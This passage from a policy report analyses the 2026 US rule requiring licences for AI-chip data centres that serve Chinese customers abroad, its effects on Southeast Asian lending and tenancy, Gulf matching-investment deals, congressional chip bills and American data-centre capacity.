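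BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed the existing licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents, but the requirement still covered only recipients of chips, not their customers. According to Crowell & Moring, the guidance also told genuine data-centre operators that they could, until further notice, keep using and servicing the chips they had. If anything, the guidance gave Chinese companies another reason to rent chips from someone else.

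The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites these figures and adds that about two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia, which would mean the region supplies about 15% of the computing Chinese companies use. Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, expects Chinese companies to lose mainly capacity for training AI models.

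### What now needs a licence

The first part of the rule depends on the destination and the recipient's nationality. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), exporters to the five named countries don't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must report those shipments monthly. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

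The second part depends on the customer and applies to data centres in every foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. American cloud companies are not exempt from this part.

| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
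|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary buys chips for Johor | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Malaysian company buys chips for Johor and serves Malaysian customers | No licence | Licence needed because of the destination |
| A Malaysian company buys 5,000 B200s for Johor and rents them to a Chinese company | No licence | Licence needed because of the destination and the customer |
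| Microsoft buys chips for Johor and serves American customers | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Microsoft buys 5,000 B200s for Johor and rents them to a Chinese company | No licence | Licence needed because of the customer |
| A Japanese company buys chips for Tokyo and serves Japanese customers | No licence | No licence |
| A Japanese company buys 5,000 B200s for Tokyo and rents them to a Chinese company | No licence | Licence needed because of the customer |

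The threshold of 12 million TPP is low, equal to about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. Nvidia sells its current systems in racks of 72 chips, and at the B200's 36,000 TPP per chip, the fifth rack would exceed the limit. Three racks of the newer GB300 would exceed it, because BIS counts a chip at whichever precision gives the highest TPP and the GB300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. By the usual rule of thumb, 333 Blackwell chips need less than 1 MW. The 18 MW that Speedmatrix rented from DayOne could support about 19 times as many.

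BIS also adds up the computing in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. For example, an operator might rent 200 B200s to Chinese customers at each of two sites. Each site provides 7.2 million TPP, which is below the limit, but if the sites are linked, their combined 14.4 million exceeds it and requires a licence.

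A Chinese company could still rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected operators, but it would need more than 100 of them to match a single 100 MW data centre. It could not easily train one large model across those sites, though it could use them to answer users' requests.

The rule also applies when a data centre changes tenants after the chips arrive. If it bought its chips for Malaysian customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers, its owner or operator then needs a licence. According to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose its ownership.

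The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. But a cluster that ranks videos can also train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption would need to know what its tenant does with the chips. A landlord that supplies only space and power usually can't see that.

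Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and a pending application is not enough. BIS says an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", so the penalty would mainly affect its future chip supply. Some owners could keep a Chinese tenant for the remaining life of their current chips. That would be a poor choice for the owner of the building in the earlier example, which needs three sets of chips over twelve years.

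Past rentals may also carry some legal risk. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS has kept part of its older view of cloud computing, but Wiley Rein says the new rule "materially narrows" what that view allows.

### How much capacity serves Chinese companies

There is no public register of data-centre tenants, so Garcia Herrero estimated the Chinese share from known owners and customers. In the base case, 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. If every unknown tenant is Chinese, the share rises to 63%. In Malaysia and Thailand it is above 45%.

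The range is wide because the tenants of about 31% of the capacity are unknown. If those tenants were Chinese as often as the known ones, the total would be about 46%:

Chinese share among known cases = 32 ÷ (100 − 31) = 46%

The true figure could be higher if Chinese companies are more secretive about where they rent. But the figure overstates how much capacity needs a licence, because it includes ordinary servers and exempt recommender systems as well as other AI computing.

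If 45% of the 1,110 MW operating in Johor in mid-2026 were linked to China, that would be about 500 MW. This seems plausible from DayOne's accounts. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026) reports that one customer, which The Information identified as ByteDance, provided 69% of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026. DayOne was then charging customers for 666 MW across all its sites. If revenue is proportional to capacity, ByteDance alone was renting about 460 MW from DayOne, though not all of it in Johor.

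Southeast Asia is more exposed than the United States would be to a similar rule because more of its data centre capacity depends on tenants. Colocation, in which landlords rent space to other companies, makes up 84% of the region's capacity, and companies that build for their own use account for the other 16%. In the United States, large technology companies built 48% of live capacity for themselves. The two most exposed owners in Southeast Asia, DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, rely heavily on ByteDance and together have 35% of the capacity held by the region's ten largest operators. American private equity firms own four of the ten, and all four firms were considering sales when Garcia Herrero wrote in late November.

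Since 2023, the region's data centres have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, in which several banks share the lending. Southeast Asian banks provided 31% (about $15 billion), European banks 19% (about $9 billion) and Chinese banks 12% (about $6 billion). El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) gives $49 billion for the whole Asia-Pacific region, so the two totals are probably based on different ways of counting loans.

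Much of that money went to projects with few or no Chinese tenants. Garcia Herrero could identify only $3.6 billion lent by Southeast Asian and Chinese banks to projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese sources, but data on such loans are scarce. Chinese banks have a larger indirect exposure through a separate loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion, or 64% of the total.

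### Why American companies can keep building in Johor

Because of the exemption, the rule makes Johor much less attractive to a Malaysian cloud company than to Microsoft. Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a "two-tier operating environment". An American company that wanted to be near Singapore before November has no new reason to move to Texas, and it now faces weaker local competition.

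The exemption applies to the company that receives the chips, which in a colocation data centre is often the tenant, so the rule is likely to change who rents the buildings sooner than who owns them. A Malaysian landlord in Johor could lease a building to Amazon, which could fill it with chips without a licence. If the landlord instead sold the building to an American fund, a Singaporean tenant would still need a licence to receive chips there.

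Selling a cloud company to an American parent would help more, because the company could then receive new chips in Johor without a licence. But it would still need a licence to serve ByteDance on a large scale. The buyer would be paying for chips, a building and a power contract, and might have to find new customers.

Bridge is a harder case because its owner, Bain Capital, is an American private equity firm, so Bridge might argue that its ultimate parent is American. Garcia Herrero treats Bridge as ineligible for the exemption. Even if Bridge qualified, its Chinese tenants would still be a problem.

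Whether American tenants can replace Chinese ones depends on how quickly the space becomes available. Johor's colocation vacancy was only 0.7% before the rule, so finding a tenant for one building should not have been difficult. Filling 500 MW at once would be harder, since Johor added only about 212 MW in the first half of 2026 and would need more than a year to add 500 MW at that pace. The space is unlikely to empty all at once, because most of DayOne's contracts last 10 to 15 years and tenants with older chips may continue to pay for their space.

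### Loans, leases and rents in the first weeks

Investors reacted immediately, and shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian engineering company, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Bank lending is a better guide to future building than share prices. Malaysian construction shares also fell after the Diffusion Rule, but most projects later went ahead.

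Four loans worth almost $7.8 billion ran into delays or lost potential lenders within about a week of the rule. Bridge's loan accounts for 85% of the total. Faisal reports no cancellations among the four.

| Borrower | Loan | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, for sites in Malaysia | $6.6 billion | Some lenders are waiting for more checks |
| Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that serves ByteDance | $480 million | Several banks are reassessing the loan |
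| Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data centre serves Alibaba | $372 million | One bank decided not to take part |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | One fund withdrew |

CFi.CN reports the fund's withdrawal in Thailand. It also reports that Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's main banks have begun reviewing their data-centre clients.

Lenders are asking for protection as well as delaying. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause to the Bridge loan that makes Bridge responsible for complying with export controls and could let the banks declare a default, according to Dina's *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (2026). Other lenders want proof of a US licence before a borrower can draw money to buy chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). A developer could then finish a $1 billion building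 and be unable to borrow the $3 billion for its chips, so a cautious one would wait for the licence before starting construction.

Bankers in Singapore expect loans for AI chips in the region to slow by six to twelve months. This may delay projects less than it seems, because new orders for servers with Nvidia's B300 already take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). If a company can place its order while it waits for a licence, a decision within six months would add no delay. If it needs the loan before it can order, the delivery time is added to the wait for the loan.

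The best-documented loss of a tenant is weaker evidence of the rule's effect. In late November, DayOne told its lenders that it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days. On 24 November the United States had put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, whose members need a licence to buy controlled goods. Malaysia then told data-centre operators not to host or serve them. DayOne would have had reason to drop Speedmatrix even without the remote access rule, and Bridge had already removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February. The 18 MW is also less than 3% of the capacity that DayOne was charging for in June.

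The reason for DayOne's suspended share listing in the United States is also unclear. CFi.CN links the suspension to the new rule, but by 21 October, almost four weeks before BIS issued the rule, DayOne was already considering a smaller or later sale. Two other data-centre companies, Firmus and AirTrunk, had put off listings that autumn as investors became warier of the industry's debts and high valuations. DayOne may try again in 2027, but people familiar with its plans say it would first have to cut every link to Megaspeed.

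A group that includes the American investment firm Blackstone may lower its offer for a portfolio of Asia-Pacific data centres, according to CFi.CN. A lower bid would fit a shift towards American owners at lower prices, but the group may not make one. By early December, the reported effects of the rule on ownership were delayed or cheaper deals, and no completed sale to an American buyer had been attributed to it.

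American customers could also take over some of the chips. Ronit Jain, head of the New York start-up Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg in an interview that Stan cites that Asian cloud companies that served Tencent and other Chinese customers now have spare capacity and are "trying to broker it into the US". Jain named no buyers or sellers, and he benefits from interest in such trades because his company is building an exchange for them. If the deals happen, American companies will use more computing without any new capacity being built in the United States.

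B300 rents fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to Liquid Compute's index. That 53-cent fall would take about $300 million off the value of the 100 MW site in the worked example. But the fall began from a level about 70% above the previous year's, and the rule had been public for only the last week or so of the period. Another index showed rents for the older B200 rising in late November. If cancelled Chinese contracts had put many chips back on the market, rents for both the B200 and the B300 would probably have fallen.

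### Where Chinese demand could go

The second part of the new rule applies based on where the customer is headquartered, so a Chinese company needs the same kind of licence for a large rental in Tokyo as for one in Johor. Deals in Japan are already under review, and ByteDance's data centres in Finland may be covered too, according to Garcia Herrero.

Moving could help non-Chinese companies avoid needing a licence. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers needs one in Johor but not in Japan or the Philippines. However, the commerce secretary could add the Philippines to the list, so a company that spent two years building there might need a licence by the time it opened.

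As written, the rule also seems to leave Chinese companies one place to rent, the United States. BIS wrote it for exports to overseas data centres, and installing a chip in Texas doesn't require an export. An American cloud company would take a considerable political risk by renting a large cluster there to ByteDance, so such rentals are unlikely to become a major source of demand for new American data centres.

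Chinese companies could try to do more of the work at home. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55 to 75% below the H100. A company would need two to four of them to replace each H100, before counting the extra power and networking. The chips' makers compete with phone and car companies for the limited output of SMIC, China's leading foundry. China could also get more Nvidia chips if BIS approves licences for the H200.

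Some Chinese buyers appear to want the newest chips badly enough to pay very high black-market prices. A B300 server costs up to $3.4 million in Shenzhen, according to Stan. With eight chips in a server, that is up to $425,000 a chip, about five times the cost per chip assumed in the worked example. Smuggling can be very profitable at such prices. If legal rentals become harder to find, more buyers may turn to smugglers, which would make the part of the rule meant to stop chips being diverted harder to enforce.

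### The arguments over the rule and what could change

BIS has a strong security case for treating remote use of chips like a physical shipment, because a Chinese developer can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. It has a weaker case for requiring a licence from every non-American company in five countries. A Thai bank that wants chips for its own staff has to apply for one because of a general risk of smuggling in Thailand. American companies are exempt, perhaps because US authorities can punish them more easily, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage.

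The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Commerce Department's press release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told reporters, according to Stan. This matters to applicants because BIS has to interpret the rule and process their licence applications. BIS has promised to review applications for Chinese customers case by case, which is less strict than a presumption of refusal but gives investors little idea of their chances of approval.

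Singapore's government is looking for a way to give "trusted access" to Singaporean companies, according to Garekar. A UAE-style arrangement that approves named companies could restore some of the access they have lost. Malaysia has told the developers of its 117 approved projects to comply. Both governments have reason to cooperate, since BIS threatens import restrictions or a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion.

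Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment, as Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early and set aside half of that capacity for Chinese clients.

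Some of that capacity might never have been built even without the rule. Malaysia's approved projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, about 22 times what its data centres were using in March. Developers had an incentive to reserve more power than they were sure to need, because the profit from using it could exceed the penalty for leaving it unused. If they now give up some of those reservations, the rule will be only part of the reason.

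Samuel Tan, who runs a Johor property consultancy, told Mustaffa that capital had not fled, but that projects with many Chinese customers, or no clear way to comply, could struggle to get funding. The law firm Katten similarly told its clients that the main risk is who the customers are, not where the data centre is, according to Faisal. The rating agency S&P expects operators to find loans harder to repay as rents fall, tenants leave and spending rises, according to Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026).

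The first chance for a change comes when the US–China trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and could demand easier access to computing in return for continued exports. Washington could agree to this by approving more licences for Chinese customers, without changing the rule. That would help DayOne's tenants but not a Malaysian company that needs chips for Malaysian customers.

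Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January. They are likely to ask how BIS will add up computing across linked sites and how operators can prove that a system only makes recommendations. But the rule is already in force, and the deadline for existing services is 29 days after comments close. Operators may have to apply for licences or end contracts before BIS answers.

Congress could also tighten the controls. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to include several export-control measures in the annual defence bill. S&P's analysts think that operators and lenders would stay cautious about new projects even if BIS withdrew the rule, because they have seen how far US policy can reach. Johor's developers kept building through sixteen months of threatened controls, but their banks may now want a licence or an American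 tenant before they lend.

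## Rules that tie foreign chip sales to investment in the United States

A country that wants American AI chips may also have to pay for data centres in the United States. The UAE accepted this condition in May 2025, and in early 2026 the US Commerce Department considered extending it to any country that wanted a very large cluster. Some members of Congress preferred to give American customers priority when chips were scarce. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was recruiting American companies to build AI systems abroad.

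### What the UAE promised

The UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). US officials call this matching investment. The promise is part of an Emirati plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, which also covers energy, semiconductors and manufacturing.

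The news service EnterpriseAM described different terms, under which the UAE would match the value of its chips dollar for dollar. In the worked example, a 100 MW site needs $3 billion of computing equipment and costs another $1 billion to build. Matching it by size would mean building a second 100 MW site for $4 billion. Matching the equipment by value would take $3 billion, enough for 75 MW of fully equipped data centres or 300 MW of empty buildings. Since the UAE may "finance" data centres, a loan or a minority stake might also count.

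Under the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the US and UAE governments agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. They also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, which the funds already wanted. Neither government has published a method for counting the investments.

The Wall Street Journal found that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would not approve Nvidia's licences to sell chips to the UAE until the country had finalised its investments in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. The delay annoyed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and several of Trump's officials. The first licences came in October 2025, after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount, according to The New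 Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE*.

Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that those licences covered several billion dollars' worth of chips for American customers, including Oracle. Oracle therefore seems to have waited for its chips because a foreign government had not finished its investment plans, over which Oracle had little control.

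When BIS exempted the main buyers in the UAE from licensing in July 2026, it announced that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments (BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). But the exemption took away Lutnick's means of enforcing that promise, because officials can no longer hold up individual shipments to Oracle or G42. Their next good opportunity to apply pressure is April 2027, when G42's approval expires.

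### American data centres with Gulf money

The UAE says it is ahead of schedule on its $1.4 trillion investment plan. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a senior Abu Dhabi official, said in June 2026 that the country was exceeding its commitments, according to WAM's *UAE, US deepen investment in key sectors* (2026). In October the Emirati ambassador put the UAE's spending and investment in the United States at hundreds of billions of dollars. He did not disclose the first-year targets or show how the projects he listed added up to that total, according to EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead* (2026). His examples included a satellite company, and WAM's include an aluminium smelter in Oklahoma, so progress on the overall plan is weak evidence of progress on data centres.

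Several of the best-known data centre investments began before the promise. In 2023, G42 was already paying for AI supercomputers in California in partnership with the chip company Cerebras. MGX was one of the four initial investors in the American Stargate project, which its partners announced in January 2025, four months before the agreement. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* predicted that the deal would speed up an American expansion G42 was already planning.

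In October 2025, after the UAE made its promise, MGX and its partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers. Aligned's 5 GW consisted of sites that it already ran or had planned, but the purchase might still count as matching investment. Khazna has finished about 300 MW of AI data centres in the UAE, and a 6% share of Aligned's 5 GW would match that. On a generous reading, the UAE could have kept its promise so far without paying for any new construction. MGX's money could still add capacity if it lets Aligned build faster than it would have under its previous owners.

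Saudi Arabia has not publicly promised to match its data centres with investment in the United States, although the Commerce Department described both Gulf chip deals as including such investment, according to Alper and Nellis of Reuters. The Saudi developer DataVolt pledged $20 billion for American AI data centres and energy projects in May 2025, but such a pledge is weak evidence of construction. Humain's American partner Global AI received chips at an existing site in New York, and it is unclear how much Saudi money went towards buying them.

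Emirati investors are also spending heavily in Europe. MEED's *UAE targets German data centres in €40bn deal* (2026) reports plans for up to 1 GW in Germany, on top of MGX's 1.4 GW project in France. The UAE does not have to match these sites in the United States, because its promise covers only data centres in the UAE. If matching became expensive, Emirati investors would have a reason to build in Europe instead.

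There is no publicly identified American data centre that Gulf investors clearly built because of a chip deal. One may exist without being known, since private funds rarely explain why they chose a project. But MGX was investing in American AI before the US government asked it to, so it would probably have made most of its investments there anyway.

### The draft rule of March 2026

The Commerce Department wanted to turn the Gulf deals into a general policy. On 26 February 2026 a draft rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" went to other agencies for review. It would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to allies as well as other countries, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The conditions became stricter with the number of chips, as Alper and Nellis reported from a document they had seen:

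| Number of chips | Power needed | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Under 3 MW | A licence, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that stops them being linked into a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Up to 290 MW | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Up to 570 MW | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
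| 200,000 or more | 570 MW or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

Few projects would have reached the top step. Two that would have are Stargate UAE, with about 350,000 chips when finished, and MGX's French site, with about 490,000. The Diffusion Rule would have let French companies import chips freely, but the new draft would have treated them much like Saudi companies.

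A buyer could have ordered 199,000 chips to avoid the investment condition, or split a larger order between two companies. To prevent this, BIS would have had to add up related orders, as it now does with linked data centres that serve Chinese customers. The choice between investment and security guarantees would also have left officials plenty of room to bargain.

Saif Khan, a former national security official now at the Institute for Progress, thought the rule could reduce smuggling and make the largest clusters more secure. But he objected to requiring licences worldwide because it suggested that the administration wanted bargaining power over its allies. People familiar with the draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome. The Commerce Department had made the same complaint about the Diffusion Rule. The department replied that it was only discussing how to formalise the approach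 it had used in the Middle East.

The Commerce Department withdrew its draft rule on AI chip exports on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official thought the administration was divided over how to lead in AI while protecting national security (Freifeld, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, 2026). An administration official played down the draft and called the discussions preliminary (Bloomberg, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). The public had known about the proposal for only eight days, too short a time to show whether it would have changed any investor's plans.

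### What a matching site costs the buyer

This table scales up the worked example to a foreign buyer that wants 200,000 chips and must also fund an equally large American data centre, including the chips in it. Both sites are assumed to earn the same rent, and the table covers one set of chips at each.

| | Foreign site alone | Foreign and American sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 400,000 |
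| Capital needed | $22.9 billion | $45.7 billion |
| NPV with capital at 6% | $5.3 billion | $10.7 billion |
| NPV with capital at 15% | $1.9 billion | $3.8 billion |
| NPV with capital at 6%, if chips rent for $6.38 an hour instead of $9 | −$3.3 billion | −$6.5 billion |

The buyer needs twice as much capital, but the second $22.9 billion buys an American data centre that earns rent. If that site is as profitable as the foreign one, the buyer gains from owning it, and the requirement leaves the buyer worse off only if it had a better use for the money.

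A matching rule favours the richest sovereign funds, whatever the quality of the projects, because other buyers would find it harder to raise the money. If borrowing twice as much raised the cost of capital for both sites from 6% to more than about 13%, the two together would be worth less than the foreign site alone at 6%. MGX can probably avoid such an increase. DayOne, which has borrowed about $7.3 billion for its expansion in Johor, would need roughly three times that amount for the American site alone. Humain is already struggling to finance its sites at home.

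A fall in rents would also reduce the buyer's income from both data centres. At a rent of $6.38 an hour, both sites lose money on their first chips. The buyer might have preferred to spread its risk by investing in something other than AI.

Delay could cost more than either. If officials hold back the foreign site's chips for six months while the buyer arranges its American investment, the delay costs between $300 million and $5.3 billion, depending mainly on whether the buyer has already paid for the chips. The upper figure is the whole value of the foreign site.

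A matching rule could still produce American construction that nobody would otherwise have paid for. The buyer could lose up to $5.3 billion on its American site, or 23% of the cost, and still find the whole deal worthwhile, because the foreign site would in effect subsidise the American one. But the buyer would have no reason to choose an unprofitable new project if the US government accepted a stake in a good existing one.

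### Putting American customers first

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act to keep chips in the United States. It would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, another arms-embargoed country or a "country of concern" (Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025).

The seller would have to publish the price and quantity and give American buyers at least 15 business days to buy some or all of the chips on the same terms. It would also have to certify that no American customer was waiting for the same or a comparable chip, that the sale would not cause such a backlog or reduce production for American customers, and that foreign buyers were not getting better terms. Without this certification, BIS would have to refuse the licence. The backlog test was stricter than the offer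 requirement because nearly every seller has American orders outstanding during a chip shortage and so could not honestly certify that it had none.

The bill would have mattered less for data centres in the Gulf or Southeast Asia than the phrase "American buyers first" suggests. It defined a country of concern as one that US intelligence believed was hosting, or intended to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an arms-embargoed country. Malaysia or Saudi Arabia would have come under the purchase rule only after such a finding. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counts about two dozen countries of concern. The bill's wider licence requirement covered every country outside groups A:4, A:5 and A:6, and would probably have applied to Malaysia before BIS's own requirement did in November 2026.

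*The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the bill to the Diffusion Rule. The comparison fits the bill's licence requirement better than its purchase rule. The Diffusion Rule would have limited where an American company put its own chips, while GAIN would not have stopped Microsoft from sending all of its chips to Johor if it could get the licences.

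Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Commercial interests explain much of this split, since large American cloud companies would gain priority access to chips, while chipmakers want as many bidders as possible. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the measure because the administration wanted to sell American technology widely abroad (Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, 2025).

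In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass the annual defence bill with GAIN in it, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version did not include GAIN. Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully to keep it out of the final bill.

Part of the idea survived in BIS's January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China, which requires the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Banks credits GAIN for this requirement (his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

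His next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. For less advanced chips, the version in the Senate's defence bill in July would require the Commerce Department to certify that exports to those countries would not reduce American supply. That version does not give American customers priority over buyers in the UAE or Malaysia.

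An earlier version could have had more effect on where companies build. The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Banks introduced it in April, would have let "trusted" American companies send chips they owned and controlled to any country outside group D:5, except Macau and Hong Kong, without the usual licence. Amazon could have filled a data centre in Riyadh as easily as one in Johor. In return, such companies would have faced limits on moving most of their computing power abroad, according to the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk, similar to the Diffusion Rule's requirement to keep half in the United States.

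In early December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the related bills would require companies to track chips sent abroad. By 9 December all three were in the House's final text of the defence bill, which Congress was on course to pass within days (The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

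### Government help to build abroad

The American AI Exports Program encourages companies to send American AI hardware overseas, which is what GAIN's supporters worried about. President Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the Commerce Department invited proposals in April 2026. Each consortium of companies has to offer a complete package of hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. In return, it can get faster licence reviews, priority for federal finance and help from US officials in finding customers, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

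The lead company must have its headquarters in the United States, and the programme excludes Chinese companies almost entirely. The department presumes that hardware meets its content standard if at least 51% of the value comes from American manufacturing. This standard could favour factories in the United States, but the foreign customer doesn't have to pay for a data centre there.

The department received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November it chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, and renamed the programme "American SI Exports", for "Super Intelligence" (IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). Selection does not come with an export contract. A second route, for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, was due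 to open on 30 November. It requires only the parts the customer needs.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government may support deals that companies would have made anyway. Rules that require matching investment could likewise reward investment that would have happened without them. For Microsoft, which already builds all over the world, the most useful benefit may be a faster licence. This is worth more when ordinary reviews are slow, and Simpson Thacher mentions reports of a backlog and staff departures at the Commerce Department.

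### Why Washington pursues both aims

In the same week of November 2026, the Commerce Department promoted 33 groups to sell AI systems abroad and began requiring licences to export chips to five more countries. The officials behind these policies disagree about what protects America's lead. Sacks wanted other countries to depend on American chips and software, and argued that security agreements could deal with smuggling. Just before the Abu Dhabi campus was announced, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, warned that the Gulf deals could undermine efforts to build AI in America, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025).

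Lutnick's answer was to let the Gulf have its data centres if American companies operated them and the UAE also paid for sites in the United States. This gave supporters of exports their customers and those who wanted construction at home a promise of investment.

The compromise works best if a lack of money is limiting data-centre construction in the United States. Gulf funds can pay for buildings, but they cannot produce more Nvidia chips or connect a site to the grid sooner. When chips or grid connections are scarce, a US site built to match a foreign one may only displace another American data centre.

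## Whether restricted construction moved to the United States

American AI data centres have grown enormously since the chip controls began, but the AI boom would have produced a lot of American construction anyway. The growth alone is therefore weak evidence that the controls moved construction to the United States. Better evidence comes from when the American share rose, the reasons companies gave for their choices of location, the size of the restricted projects and who got the chips that foreign buyers were refused.

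### American capacity and spending

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres around the world, most of them American. Their servers and network equipment can draw 15.7 GW, and cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW. The five largest are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. The list leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and includes planned sites only once construction has started. If the missing sites use as much power per unit of computing as the listed ones, the world has about 44 GW of AI data centres. At a 72% share, the United States would have about 32 GW, or between 19 and 49 GW given the uncertainty about coverage.

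Spending is easier to follow from year to year. The table shows the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as reported by Quartz (2026), alongside the size of the largest AI data centre. The sizes for 2024 and 2025 are estimates based on Epoch AI's finding that the record size has doubled every ten months.

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Largest AI data centre at the end of the year, excluding cooling |
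|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $224 billion | About 240 MW |
| 2025 | $413 billion | About 540 MW |
| 2026 | $600 billion to $700 billion, projected | 1,246 MW |

The spending figures are company-wide, so they include foreign sites, ordinary servers and Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a narrower figure for the United States. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double the earlier share. That is roughly $450 billion a year, which would pay for 11 to 15 GW of new data centres a year at $30 billion to $40 billion per GW.

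Estimates of the American share of world computing power depend on what they count:

| Measure | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Computing power of AI chips, traced through customs and production records | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| The same, new chips only | First half of 2026 | 78% | Not given |

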